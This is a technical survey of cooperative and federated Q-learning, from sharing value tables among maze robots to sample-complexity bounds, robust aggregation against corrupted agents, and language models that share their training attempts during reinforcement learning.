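In *A Study on Expertise of Agents and Its Effects on Cooperative Q-Learning*, Araabi, Mastoureshgh and Ahmadabadi (2007) developed an algorithm that identifies these areas of expertise from the agent's transitions between states, so nobody has to divide the task in advance. They argue that scores for individual states capture the same areas implicitly. Their three methods for combining tables by area outperformed learning alone, plain averaging and weighting by a single score.

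Blackmore points out that scoring irregular areas takes no less memory than scoring every state. The robot must store which area each state belongs to, which also takes one number per state. Areas save memory only if a short formula can describe them.

Experience counting goes further by comparing the agents on each action in each state. This helps explain why Cunningham and Cao found a large benefit among agents with equal practice, whereas the hunters gained almost nothing. Agents that have completed the same number of episodes may have tried different actions in many states. A single score doesn't show these differences, because all the agents have roughly the same total.

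### Repeating the maze experiment

Blackmore and Steve Block, the project's other member, checked these findings. They trained three robots for 50 trials each in separate sections of a maze, let them share once using a score for each state, and tested every robot from all three starting points. A state's score was the sum of the absolute values of all rewards and punishments received there.

Robots that had not shared did well in the section where they had trained but badly at first in the other two. After sharing, all three did well in every section from the start. Sharing did not improve a robot's performance in the section where it had trained, so the benefit came from learning about the other sections rather than from better estimates of what it already knew.

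In a simpler maze with a single start and goal, sharing had no noticeable effect on three robots that had each practised for 50 trials. When the robots had practised for 100, 50 and 10 trials, sharing let the two with less practice match the best one almost immediately, but the best one again gained nothing.

Blackmore also replaced the weighted average with a simpler rule, in which every robot copied each state's values from the robot with the highest score there. In the maze with separate sections this worked about as well, because one robot had usually learned far more about a state than the others, and a weighted average gave it nearly all the weight. How finely the robots divided the task mattered more than the exact weights. Copying leaves every robot with the same table, and Nili Ahmadabadi and Asadpour argue that this makes a group less able to adapt when its environment changes.

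### Loops in a stitched table

Combining the tables state by state created a new problem. One robot's values may lead from cell X to its neighbour Y, while another's lead from Y back to X. Each move may make sense as part of that robot's full route. But if the combined table takes its values for X from the first robot and its values for Y from the second, a robot that always follows the highest value will go back and forth between the two cells forever.

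Blackmore found that such loops were common after sharing. When the robots stopped learning during the tests, their performance was "dismal": they got stuck in a loop, occasionally escaped through a random movement, and then usually fell into another. When they kept learning, the loops disappeared, because each pass around a loop lowers the values that keep the robot in it.

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the learning rate is 1 and there is no discounting. Going from X to Y has a value of −5, as does going from Y to X. The next-best action in each cell has a value of −7.5.

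| Step | Update | New value |
|---|---|---|
| X to Y | −1 + (−5) | −6 |
| Y to X | −1 + (−6) | −7 |
| X to Y | −1 + (−7) | −8 |
| Y to X | −1 + (−7.5) | −8.5 |

The robot is now back at X, where going to Y is worth −8 and the alternative is worth −7.5, so it leaves the loop. In the third row, the value of going to Y drops below that of the alternative, so the last update uses −7.5. With a smaller learning rate, the robot would need more passes around the loop before leaving it.

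A test that freezes the value tables right after combining them could make a useful method of sharing look like a failure, even though a little more practice would repair the tables.

### Old knowledge with a high score

Blackmore and Block changed the maze between training and testing and found that further practice did not correct every error. In most cases the robots coped well, learning to avoid new obstacles and recovering quickly when two of three doors were closed. But the experimenters managed to build a maze in which sharing did serious harm.

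In that maze, two long routes led to the goal, one through a top door and the other through a bottom door. One robot trained with only the top door open. The experimenters then closed that door and opened the bottom one before the other robot trained. Only the bottom door was open during the tests, so the second robot's table was correct and the first robot's was out of date. After they shared, the robot with the correct table did much worse than it would have alone. Even 70 trials later, both robots often reached the limit of 1,000 steps without finding the goal.

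The scores caused this problem. Away from the goal, a robot's score for a state rose only when it passed through that state and received the penalty for taking a step. A robot that had wandered lost in an area for thousands of steps was therefore rated more expert there than one that had quickly found the way through. The same flaw made unskilled hunters look expert when their score counted only punishments.

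Blackmore's remedy was to let old experience fade. At each time step, the robot multiplies its score for a state by a constant λ between 0 and 1, then adds the size of any new reward or punishment there:

e(new) = λ · e(old) + |r|

With this change, both robots found nearly optimal routes within 20 trials. Some errors remained because the up-to-date robot stopped visiting other cells once it had settled on a good route. Its scores in those cells faded, although its values were still correct. In some of them the outdated robot still had the higher score, so the outdated values replaced the correct ones. Blackmore suggests using the size of the Q-values themselves as the score, since large values away from the goal show that a robot has found a route to it.

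## Many agents learning in identical environments

Blackmore's robots went wrong because they used knowledge from before the maze changed. When K agents practise in parallel in identical, unchanging environments, their tables don't go out of date in this way. The main question is then how much each agent gains as the group grows. The usual target is a linear speedup, in which each agent needs only 1/K of the practice it would need alone.

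### Sixteen players and one network

Mnih, Badia and colleagues at Google DeepMind came close to a linear speedup on Atari video games in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They ran up to 16 processor threads on one computer, each playing its own copy of the game and all sharing one neural network. Each thread played a few steps, computed a gradient from them and applied it to the shared weights without waiting for the others.

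The parallel players also made training more stable. One agent's successive steps resemble each other, which can make training a neural network unstable. Experience replay solves this by mixing in old steps, but it works only with off-policy methods. Sixteen players are usually in different parts of the game, so their combined updates are varied enough without replay. This let Mnih and colleagues train on-policy methods too, including asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), the best known of the four methods they tested. A3C learns a policy and a value estimate, and makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the estimate.

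The table shows how many times faster each method reached a fixed score than it did with one thread, averaged over seven games. Sarsa is an on-policy relative of Q-learning.

| Method | 2 threads | 4 threads | 8 threads | 16 threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step Q-learning | 3.0 | 6.3 | 13.3 | 24.1 |
| One-step Sarsa | 2.8 | 5.9 | 13.1 | 22.1 |
| Multi-step Q-learning | 2.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 | 17.2 |
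| A3C | 2.1 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 12.5 |

Sixteen threads can play at most 16 times as many frames as one thread in the same time. One-step Q-learning became more than 16 times faster, so it must also have needed about a third fewer frames in total. Mnih and colleagues believe the extra threads reduce a bias in the one-step methods. As in Berenji and Vengerov's partly observed world, K agents did better than one agent with K times the practice.

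A3C had the smallest speedup but the best scores. After four days on 16 processor cores, its strongest version averaged 623% of the human score over 57 games. The best earlier method averaged 464% after eight days on a graphics processor, although its median score was slightly higher (128% against 113%).

### Separate tables and a server

Threads on one computer can update shared weights almost for free. Robots in different buildings cannot, and their owners may not want to send out raw recordings. In federated learning, agents keep their data, train on it locally and send only the results to a central server. Federated Q-learning repeats four steps:

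1. The server sends every agent the same Q-table.
2. Each agent takes τ local steps in its own copy of the environment. After each one, it updates the entry for the state and action it has just tried.
3. Each agent sends its table to the server.
4. The server averages the tables entry by entry.

This is how Tan's hunters averaged their tables, except that a server now does the averaging. Recent work has added proofs of how much practice the agents need, but they assume that each agent explores with a fixed policy, whereas Tan's hunters changed their behaviour as they learned.

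Khodadadian, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to prove a linear speedup for agents that take several local steps between averages and learn from continuous runs, in which each state depends on the one before. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their bound has this form:

expected squared error ≤ start-up error + C₂ · α / K + C₃ · (τ − 1) · α²

Here α is the learning rate, and C₂ and C₃ depend on the task. The start-up error comes from the initial table and shrinks quickly with training. The second term comes from random transitions, and averaging K independent tables divides it by K. The third comes from the tables drifting apart during the local steps. Adding agents does not reduce this term, but lowering the learning rate does, because it depends on α².

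To bring the error in every entry below ε, each agent then needs a number of steps on the order of

|S|² / (K · μ_min⁵ · (1 − γ)⁹ · ε²)

|S| is the number of states, and μ_min is the smallest share of its steps that any agent spends on any state-action pair. Doubling K halves the number of steps, so the speedup is linear. But that compares the group with the same formula at K = 1. The best bound for an independent learner, which Woo and colleagues quote from earlier work, is much lower:

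1 / (μ_min · (1 − γ)⁴ · ε²)

The group's formula gives a smaller number than this only if K exceeds |S|² / (μ_min⁴ · (1 − γ)⁵). For Tan's hunter, with 26 states, 104 table entries and a discount factor of 0.9, K would have to exceed about 8,000 trillion hunters.

This upper bound gives an amount of practice that is certainly enough, but the agents may need far less. It therefore doesn't show that groups learn slowly, and Tan's hunters did gain from a group of two. The bound is too loose to show whether an agent gains by joining a group. It also gives no guarantee if even one agent never visits some entry, because μ_min is then zero.

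### Joint coverage

Woo and colleagues analysed the same algorithm again and proved a much tighter bound. They also proposed a second version, in which the server gives more weight to agents that have visited an entry more often. The steps needed per agent are on the order of

equal averaging: C_het / (K · μ_avg · (1 − γ)⁵ · ε²)

visit weighting: 1 / (K · μ_avg · (1 − γ)⁵ · ε²)

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ε is again the largest error allowed in any entry. Each agent spends some share of its steps on each state-action pair. These shares are averaged over the agents, and μ_avg is the smallest average for any pair. The heterogeneity factor C_het measures how differently the agents explore. It is the largest ratio of one agent's share for a pair to the average share for that pair. C_het is 1 if all agents explore alike, and it never exceeds K.

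If one agent never visits some state-action pair, μ_min is zero, but μ_avg stays above zero as long as another agent visits that pair. Each pair therefore needs to be visited by at least one agent, not all of them.

This works because all the agents start each round from the same table. An agent that does not visit an entry sends back the value it received, which slows learning of that entry but does not push it in the wrong direction. Suppose an entry should be 10 and starts at 0, and only one agent in ten visits it. If that agent brings its own copy to 10 in every round, the average rises to 1, 1.9, 2.7 and so on, and passes 9 after 22 rounds.

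Visit weighting speeds this up. For each entry, agent k gets the weight

w(k) = (1 − α)^(−N(k)) / Σ (1 − α)^(−N(j))

N(k) is the number of times agent k has visited the pair since the last average, and the sum runs over all agents j. After N updates, a fraction (1 − α)^N of the old value remains in the entry, so entries that retain less of it get more weight.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a fixed target, 20 visits to a table entry move an agent's value 88% of the way to the target. If nine other agents have not visited the entry, equal averaging moves the shared value only 8.8% of the way. Visit weighting gives the agent that did visit a weight of 48% and moves the shared value 42% of the way. The agents must send their visit counts along with their tables, which doubles the communication in each round. Unlike the hunters' expertness weights, these counts cover only practice since the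 last average.

### Ten agents with separate areas

Suppose ten agents learn a task with 1,000 state-action pairs. Each agent visits its own 100 pairs equally often and never visits the other 900. Each pair gets 1/100 of one agent's visits and none of the other agents' visits, so its average share is 1/1,000 and μ_avg = 1/1,000. The heterogeneity factor is (1/100) / (1/1,000) = 10, the highest possible value for ten agents.

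If one unit of practice is 1 / ((1 − γ)⁵ · ε²) steps, each agent needs on the order of 10 / (10 × 1/1,000) = 1,000 units with equal averaging and 1 / (10 × 1/1,000) = 100 units with visit weighting.

An agent confined to its own 100 pairs could never learn the whole table alone. If an independent learner could visit all 1,000 pairs equally often, its bound would be 1,000 / ((1 − γ)⁴ · ε²) steps, which is also 100 units at a discount factor of 0.9. The group's bound contains an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ), or 10, which cancels the speedup from having ten agents. The provable gain in this example comes entirely from the agents together covering all the pairs.

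At γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, a unit is 100,000 steps, so 100 units are 10 million steps per agent. The full bound also includes several logarithmic factors, which together multiply this figure by more than 10,000 if the guarantee is to hold with 95% probability. It also includes a constant that Woo and colleagues describe only as sufficiently large.

The bound also adds a start-up term, which does not depend on ε. It grows with the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before an agent's position no longer depends on where it started. Leaving out the same constant and logarithms, the start-up term for equal averaging in this example is 100 million steps times the mixing time, which is at least as much as its 1,000 units at ε = 1. For visit weighting, the term is only about 100,000 steps if the mixing time is at most 10. The start-up term matters less as ε gets smaller.

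The tenfold advantage of visit weighting comes from comparing the amounts of practice in two guarantees, and the real difference may be much smaller. Both theorems limit how far the agents' tables can drift apart between averages. For ten agents and γ = 0.9, the learning rate times the number of local steps must not exceed 0.00625. The largest visit weight is then less than 1% above the smallest, so the two rules give almost the same average.

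Visit weighting matters when agents learn faster or average less often. Woo and colleagues tested this on a task with 20 actions and two states, one of which earned a reward of 1 per step. Each agent repeated a single action throughout, so it could learn only two of the 40 table entries, and the group needed at least 20 agents to cover the table.

With 20 agents and 50 local steps between averages, both methods reached the correct values, but visit weighting did so much faster. Visit weighting used a learning rate of 0.05 in these runs, so the learning rate times the number of local steps was 2.5. An agent visited each of its entries about 25 times per round, which gave it about 16% of the weight in the average for that entry, compared with 5% under equal averaging.

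Woo and colleagues also varied the number of agents from 20 to 100, with 300 steps each. Larger groups had smaller errors under both rules, and the gain was greater with visit weighting. When the agents averaged after every step, the two rules performed about equally well. With more local steps between averages, equal averaging got steadily worse, while visit weighting improved up to 50 local steps and got worse at 75 and 100.

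### How often agents must communicate

To reach a small error, the asynchronous method above needs up to about K / (μ_avg · (1 − γ)) rounds of communication. With the ten agents and γ = 0.9, that is up to about 100,000 rounds, and each agent sends 1,000 values per round.

Salgia and Chi (2024), in *The Sample-Communication Complexity Trade-off in Federated Q-Learning*, asked how few communication rounds are enough. They gave every agent a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action, so that coverage would not be an issue. They proved that standard federated Q-learning gains nothing from extra agents unless the number of rounds is at least on the order of 1/(1 − γ), up to logarithmic factors. The value of 1/(1 − γ) is 10 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99.

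Q-learning agents that rarely communicate overestimate action values because their updates take the maximum of noisy local estimates, and averaging their tables later cannot remove the error. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and an agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 9 or 11. The larger of the two estimates is 10.5 on average. If 100 agents each take the maximum and then average their results, the answer is still about 10.5, because every agent's maximum has the same upward bias. If they average their estimates first, each averaged estimate is typically off by only 0.1, and the maximum is about 10.06.

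When agents only evaluate a fixed policy, the update does not take a maximum over actions. Salgia and Chi note that, in this case, earlier work had shown that averaging the agents' estimates once, at the end, can give a linear speedup.

The paper's own method, Fed-DVR-Q, reaches the minimum order of both samples and communication. Each agent replaces many small, noisy updates with one larger update based on a batch of samples, and the server averages after every update. The method runs in epochs, each of which halves the error. At the start of an epoch, the agents pool a large sample to estimate the update targets for a fixed reference table. After that, they only need to estimate how the targets change as the current table moves away from the reference. They use the same sampled next states for both tables, so much of the noise cancels.

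The table compares the bounds for agents with simulators, where n is the number of state-action pairs. It omits constants, logarithms and start-up costs.

| Method | Samples per agent | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, one agent | n / ((1 − γ)⁴ · ε²) | none |
| Q-learning with reduced noise, one agent | n / ((1 − γ)³ · ε²) | none |
| Equal averaging (Woo and colleagues) | n / (K · (1 − γ)⁵ · ε²) | K / (1 − γ) |
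| Fed-DVR-Q (Salgia and Chi) | n / (K · (1 − γ)³ · ε²) | 1 / (1 − γ) |

At γ = 0.9, equal averaging needs more than 100 agents for its bound to beat that of the best single-agent method in the table. Fed-DVR-Q's bound has the same dependence on γ as that method's, so it improves on the single-agent bound in direct proportion to the number of agents.

The stated number of rounds also leaves out a constant. With γ = 0.9, a target error of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.5, Salgia and Chi's settings give seven epochs of 41 rounds each, or 287 rounds rather than 10. The total does not depend on the number of agents.

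On a task with three states and two actions, five agents using the method with 10 million samples each reached a smaller error than with equal averaging and sent far fewer bits. As the group grew from 5 to 25 agents, the number of samples each agent needed to reach an error of 0.03 fell in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of agents, while the amount of communication stayed the same.

### Tasks without a discount factor

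All these bounds grow without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Some tasks, such as running a machine indefinitely, have no natural discount factor, and the aim is the highest average reward per step. Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, extended federated Q-learning to such tasks by raising the discount factor towards 1 in stages. In one of their two schedules, the factor is 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 in the first three stages, and the agents average their tables once at the end of each stage.

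Their proof again gives every agent a simulator. It also requires a core set of states in which the agent can get from any state to any other, while it eventually leaves all states outside the core for good. The best average reward is then the same from every starting state, although some starts still earn more in total before the agent settles into its long-run behaviour. Let h be the difference in total reward between the best and worst starts under the best policy. To estimate the best average reward to within ε, each agent needs on the order of

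n · h³ / (K · ε³)

samples, and the group needs about h/ε rounds, however many agents it has. Halving the error takes eight times as many samples but only twice as many rounds.

Finding a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best takes more samples, n · h⁵ / (K · ε⁵) per agent. This is still a linear speedup, but only compared with ordinary Q-learning. Jiao and colleagues cite a more elaborate single-agent method from 2025 that needs n · h² / ε² samples. If ε is a tenth of h, the federated bound is lower only with more than 1,000 agents. They defend using ordinary Q-learning because it is simple and widely used.

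### Agents that send false values

So far, we have assumed that every agent reports its results honestly. One faulty sensor or hostile participant can ruin a plain average. If nine agents report 10 and the tenth reports −1,000,000, the average is −99,991. In *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, Maity and Mitra (2026) studied how much a group can still gain when some of its agents send false values.

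A share q of the agents, less than half, is assumed to be corrupted. These agents have access to the MDP, the algorithm and every agent's data, and they can send any numbers. The server is given an upper limit on q but not told which agents are corrupted.

Replacing the average with a trimmed mean, which limits the influence of extreme values, is not enough. Honest agents also disagree, because they have seen different random transitions and their tables drift apart during local steps. A corrupted agent's values can fall within the range of the honest ones and escape trimming. In Maity and Mitra's method, agents keep the server's table fixed for a whole epoch instead of updating it locally. They compute the Q-learning target from every step and send the average target for each entry, so the honest reports lie close together. The server then takes a trimmed mean for each entry and makes one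 update.

After T steps per agent, the largest error in the table is at most on the order of

[1 / √(K · T) + q / √T] / (√μ_min · (1 − γ)^2.5)

This leaves out constants and logarithms, and μ_min is again the smallest share of steps that any agent spends on any pair. Both terms shrink with more practice, so corrupted agents slow learning but cannot stop it. Adding agents, however, reduces only the first term. Once K exceeds about 1/q², the second term is larger, and further agents help little if the corrupted share stays the same. That happens at about 100 agents if 10% are corrupted, and at about 10,000 if 1% are.

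Maity and Mitra proved that no other method can do much better, since an error on the order of q/√T is unavoidable even if the server sees all the raw data. Their proof uses a task with a single state and action, where corrupted agents can make two different reward distributions look identical. The proof does not show whether the dependence on μ_min is also unavoidable, though they suspect it is.

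The method needs only about log(K · T) / (1 − γ) rounds, but it needs a fairly large group of agents. With 5,000 table entries, a million steps per agent and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires at least 57.

Maity and Mitra simulated 2,000 agents in a grid world with 100 states and 50 actions. Under plain averaging, two corrupted agents (0.1%) made the table useless. With the trimmed mean, learning remained stable in tests with up to 1% of agents corrupted, and the final error was around 0.01. The results were almost the same whether the corrupted agents sent huge numbers, reversed the honest agents' average, stayed close to that average to avoid detection, or chose the most harmful sign for each entry.

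The main theorem assumes that each step is an independent sample. To cover continuous runs, Maity and Mitra analyse a version that keeps only steps far enough apart to be nearly independent. Their simulations suggest that skipping steps is more useful for the proof than for learning. In one test, the theory required keeping one step in 140, which left each agent with 60 of its 8,400 steps. The error was 5.0 when the agents used only those 60 steps and 0.02 when they used all 8,400.

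They also cover agents that each visit only part of the task, but beyond joint coverage, each state-action pair must be visited by many agents, fewer than half of them corrupted. The ten agents with separate areas do not meet this condition, because each entry has only one source. If one of those agents sends false values for its 100 entries, the server has nothing to compare them with, and Q-learning can carry the errors into the other 900.

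## Language models that share their training attempts

Language models of different sizes and from different companies can exchange their attempts at a problem because the attempts are ordinary text. Agents can merge Q-tables, by contrast, only if they have the same states and actions.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In MDP terms, the state is the problem plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward comes at the end. Much of the reinforcement learning done on language models uses mathematics or programming problems whose answers a program can check, with a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

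### Learning from a group of attempts

A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

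If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight succeed. Total failure is common on hard problems. If a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts, all eight will fail about 66% of the time. A correct attempt from another model could be very useful when all eight fail.

GRPO is an on-policy method that can use slightly old data. For each token, it computes the importance ratio between the model's current policy and the policy that generated the attempt. It typically clips this ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, which limits how far one batch of attempts can move the policy.

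### Eight small models in a swarm

In *Sharing is Caring*, Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025) tested sharing with a method called Swarm Sampling Policy Optimization (SAPO). They work at Gensyn, which develops software for training models across many people's computers. Their main experiment used eight copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open language model.

The models trained for 2,000 rounds on nine kinds of automatically generated puzzle, including arithmetic, logic and calendar problems. In each round, a model trained on eight items, each consisting of a question and eight attempts at it. Without sharing, the model produced all eight items itself, while with sharing it produced fewer and took the rest from the other models. It treated the borrowed text as its own, calculating how likely it would have been to write each token.

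| Own items | Items from others | Total reward | Change | Average times others used each item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 561.79 | baseline | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 854.43 | 52% more | 0.33 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093.31 | 95% more | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 945.87 | 68% more | 3 |

With six borrowed items, the average reward swung widely during training. Amico and colleagues suggest that this happened because good models got worse by training on weaker models' answers, and because the models took too much from the shared pool while adding too little.

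The last column supports the second reason. When each model borrowed six items per round, the group produced only 16 new items but borrowed 48 times. All eight models were training on mostly the same few items, so a bad batch could set back the whole group at once. Berenji and Vengerov's agents also did worse when sharing made them too alike.

The learning rate may have made the swings larger. Amico and colleagues report using 0.001, a thousand times the rate in three of the later studies described below.

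### Did sharing cause the gain?

Filtering gave the sharing models a benefit unrelated to who wrote the attempts. Before borrowing from the shared pool, they removed every item with zero advantage, from which they would have learned nothing. The models that trained alone had to use all their own items, including those with zero advantage.

This probably made a large difference, because success was rare. The baseline total, divided over eight models and 2,000 rounds, is 0.035 points per model per round. If that is the average score per attempt, about three-quarters of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. A lone model would then get about two useful items per round, while a model with four items of its own and four filtered ones would get about five.

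A fairer baseline would let a lone model attempt extra questions and discard the useless items. However, the models that borrowed four items each earned more reward than the lone models while writing only half as many attempts.

Some of the measured gain from sharing may also come from learning to format answers correctly. Amico and colleagues at first gave a separate reward for correct formatting, then dropped it because the right format spread through the swarm almost immediately. A model training alone cannot pick up the format from others, so it needed that reward more.

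The score is the total training reward over the whole run. The puzzles were newly generated each time, so a model could not raise its score by memorising answers. But the total does not show which group was best at the end, and there was no separate final test. The paper also does not make clear whether the totals include rewards on borrowed items. Every borrowed item that passed the filter contained at least one correct attempt, so counting them would raise the sharing models' scores even if those models had learned nothing.

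An open trial avoided some of these problems. Thousands of volunteers trained models on their own computers, and a central judge gave each model a random question after every round. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters did significantly better in the swarm than alone after about 175 rounds. The stronger Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, did about equally well either way.

The volunteers' models borrowed attempts at random, without filtering, so filtering cannot explain the gain for Qwen2.5. Amico and colleagues think better selection might have helped the stronger model too. That model may also have had less to learn from the others, like the most practised robot in Blackmore's maze.

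### Sharing attempts, scores or single answers

In mutual reinforcement learning, several models train at the same time on the same problems and exchange information, but each keeps its own weights. Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026) compared three amounts of sharing in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*.

The main experiment paired Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialized for mathematics, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a general model. Both trained on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and made five attempts at each.

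In the first method, each model added all its partner's attempts to its own group and trained on all of them. In the second, the models exchanged only rewards. Each trained on its own attempts but evaluated them partly against the pair's combined rewards. In the third, a model received one correct answer from its partner only when all five of its own attempts had failed. It then made a small extra update to make that answer more likely, alongside its normal GRPO update.

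When the two models exchanged whole attempts, their token probabilities couldn't be compared directly because the models split text into tokens differently. One might split "algorithm" into three tokens and the other into two. Liu and colleagues added up the sender's log-probabilities for each word and divided the total evenly among the receiver's tokens for that word.

Sharing only on failure gave the best results. The table shows the gain in MATH accuracy over the untrained models, in percentage points.

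| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 16.9 | 21.5 |
| GRPO, borrowing a correct answer on failure | 17.9 | 25.3 |
| GRPO alone, then imitating the partner's correct answers | 8.8 | 14.6 |

Liu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the mathematics model's one-point gain could be chance. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.9 points across repeated runs of similar models. The general model's 3.8-point gain is harder to explain by chance.

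The last row shows that a model can get worse when it imitates a partner's correct answers after its own training has ended. Liu and colleagues attribute this to copying answers to problems the model could already solve, without GRPO updates to keep it close to its own way of reasoning. But the imitation stage also used a different learning rate and trained only a small set of added weights, so the comparison does not isolate either proposed cause.

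When the models exchanged rewards, both did at least as well as with GRPO alone for most of the training. Exchanging whole attempts helped the stronger model at times but slowed the weaker one, and the pair's average accuracy fell. Exchanging whole attempts worked much worse without importance ratios based on the sender's probabilities, with the mathematics model finishing at 58% instead of 69% and the general model peaking near 54% before falling to 46%.

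The methods also differ in how much extra processing they require from the models, which Liu and colleagues measured on a batch of about 3.24 million tokens. Exchanging rewards required none. Borrowing on failure added 21,168 tokens, or 0.65%. Exchanging whole attempts required the receiving models to process all 3.24 million tokens again to calculate their own probabilities.

### How often a partner can help

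Borrowing on failure adds little overhead because it is rare. In a batch of 256 MATH problems, the mathematics model borrowed an answer for nine and the general model for seven. Both models failed on another 61, so the partner could help with only nine of the 70 problems on which the mathematics model failed completely.

If the learner solves a problem with probability p, its partner with probability q, and each makes K attempts, the chance of borrowing is

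(1 − p)^K · [1 − (1 − q)^K]

With five attempts each and q = 0.5, a learner that succeeds 10% of the time borrows on 57% of its tries. Once it succeeds half the time, it borrows on only 3%. The learner therefore borrows less as it improves, without anyone deciding when to stop the sharing, whereas Nili Ahmadabadi and Asadpour's hunters had to detect when to stop.

The gains were larger for a pair from different companies, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-3B. On several multiple-choice tests, borrowing on failure raised their accuracy by 10 to 30 points over GRPO alone. However, these runs lasted only 50 steps, and a correct answer in the wrong format counted as a failure. A borrowed answer shows the model both the right format and the right reasoning, so some of the gain may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

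*Learning Beyond What You Sample* (2026) extends the idea by replacing the learner's whole failed group with its partner's group, including the partner's wrong attempts. Each attempt keeps the advantage it had in the partner's group. This brings back the problem of learning from another policy's data, so the method gives less weight to attempts that fit the learner's policy poorly and clips the importance ratios.

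### The variance cost of another model's attempts

Importance ratios correct for the difference between two policies, but they make the estimate noisier. Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the variance of the corrected update that is proportional to

1 + χ² = Σ π(y)² / μ(y)

Here π(y) is the learner's probability of giving response y, μ(y) is its partner's, and the sum runs over all possible responses. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is zero if the two policies are identical.

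Suppose there are two possible responses. The learner gives each with probability 0.5, while its partner gives the first with probability 0.9 and the second with 0.1. Then

1 + χ² = 0.25 / 0.9 + 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.8

By this measure, the learner needs about 2.8 of its partner's attempts to get as precise an estimate as from one of its own. This is mostly because the partner rarely gives the second response, so that response has a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 when it does appear.

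With the roles reversed, the figure is only 1.6. A learner that rarely varies its behavior can use data from a partner that explores widely, but its own data helps that partner little.

A long answer involves many choices, and their factors multiply. Ten independent choices like the one above would give a factor of about 2.8 to the tenth power, or about 27,000. Practical methods therefore limit the ratios, which reduces the noise but introduces a bias. If we clip the ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2, the first response has a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the second has a weight of 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12. The first therefore has six times the weight of the second, even though the learner gives both equally often.

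### When shared data point the wrong way

Leaving out the correction altogether can reverse the update. Liu and colleagues prove this with a problem that has three possible answers, A, B and C, of which only A is correct. The learner usually answers B, and its partner nearly always answers C. The table shows one case their proof covers.

| Answer | Learner's probability | Partner's probability | Advantage | Update from learner's data | Update from partner's data |
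|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.333 | 0.04 | 0.67 | +0.222 | +0.124 |
| B (wrong) | 0.627 | 0.04 | −0.33 | −0.209 | +0.170 |
| C (wrong) | 0.04 | 0.92 | −0.33 | −0.013 | −0.295 |

Each advantage is measured relative to the learner's average reward of 1/3. The last two columns show the average change to each answer's score. Softmax, the formula that Tan's hunters used to choose their moves, turns these scores into probabilities. One full step on the learner's own data would raise its accuracy from 33.3% to 43.2%, while the same step on its partner's data would lower it to 32.8%.

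The partner's data consist almost entirely of failures with C, so the update makes the learner less likely to answer C. The other answers become more likely in proportion to how often the learner already gives them, and most of the increase goes to B, which is also wrong. The learner already almost never answered C, so it gains very little from avoiding it.

Importance ratios would restore the right direction on average, but 1 + χ² is 12.6 here, so the learner would need many more attempts to estimate that direction reliably.

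The reversal in this example depends on judging the partner's attempts by the learner's average, so a simpler remedy is to judge them by the partner's own average. The partner is correct only 4% of the time, so a failure with C then has an advantage of −0.04, and a success with A has 0.96. With these advantages, the uncorrected update raises A and lowers both wrong answers. SAPO's items had this protection because all eight attempts at a question came from the same model. Discarding the partner's failures would also work here, since only its successes with A would remain.

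### Tests with other models

In *F-TIS*, Blagoev, Ersoy and colleagues (2026) tested both remedies on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which they trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Some of the researchers, including Blagoev, work at Gensyn, so this is not an independent check on SAPO.

When each model treated its partner's attempts as its own, as in SAPO, both did significantly worse than when trained alone. Much of the harm disappeared when the models ignored a partner's below-average attempts that were very unlike their own. Adding importance ratios capped at 2 brought both models to about the same final accuracy as training alone, although they learned more slowly at first. When Blagoev and colleagues instead mixed both models' attempts in each group and computed advantages from the shared average, the larger model got worse.

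Zhang and colleagues ran a broader test, with six pairings of models and seven mathematics benchmarks. They included the control that SAPO lacked, in which a model trained alone on twice as many of its own attempts. The table gives average accuracy in percent for two of the pairings.

| Model | Untrained | Alone | Alone, twice the attempts | Plain pooling | Corrected pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
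| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 33.8 | 46.7 | 46.5 | 42.5 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.2 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 52.6 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.5 | 68.4 | 69.1 | 58.3 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 78.9 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 69.1 | 81.8 |

The first two models trained together, as did the last two. Plain pooling caused negative transfer in all four, and the last two scored lower after training than before. Plain pooling also did worse than training alone in the other pairings. However, two models each have the same plain-pooling scores on all seven benchmarks with two different partners, so some of these results are probably not from separate runs.

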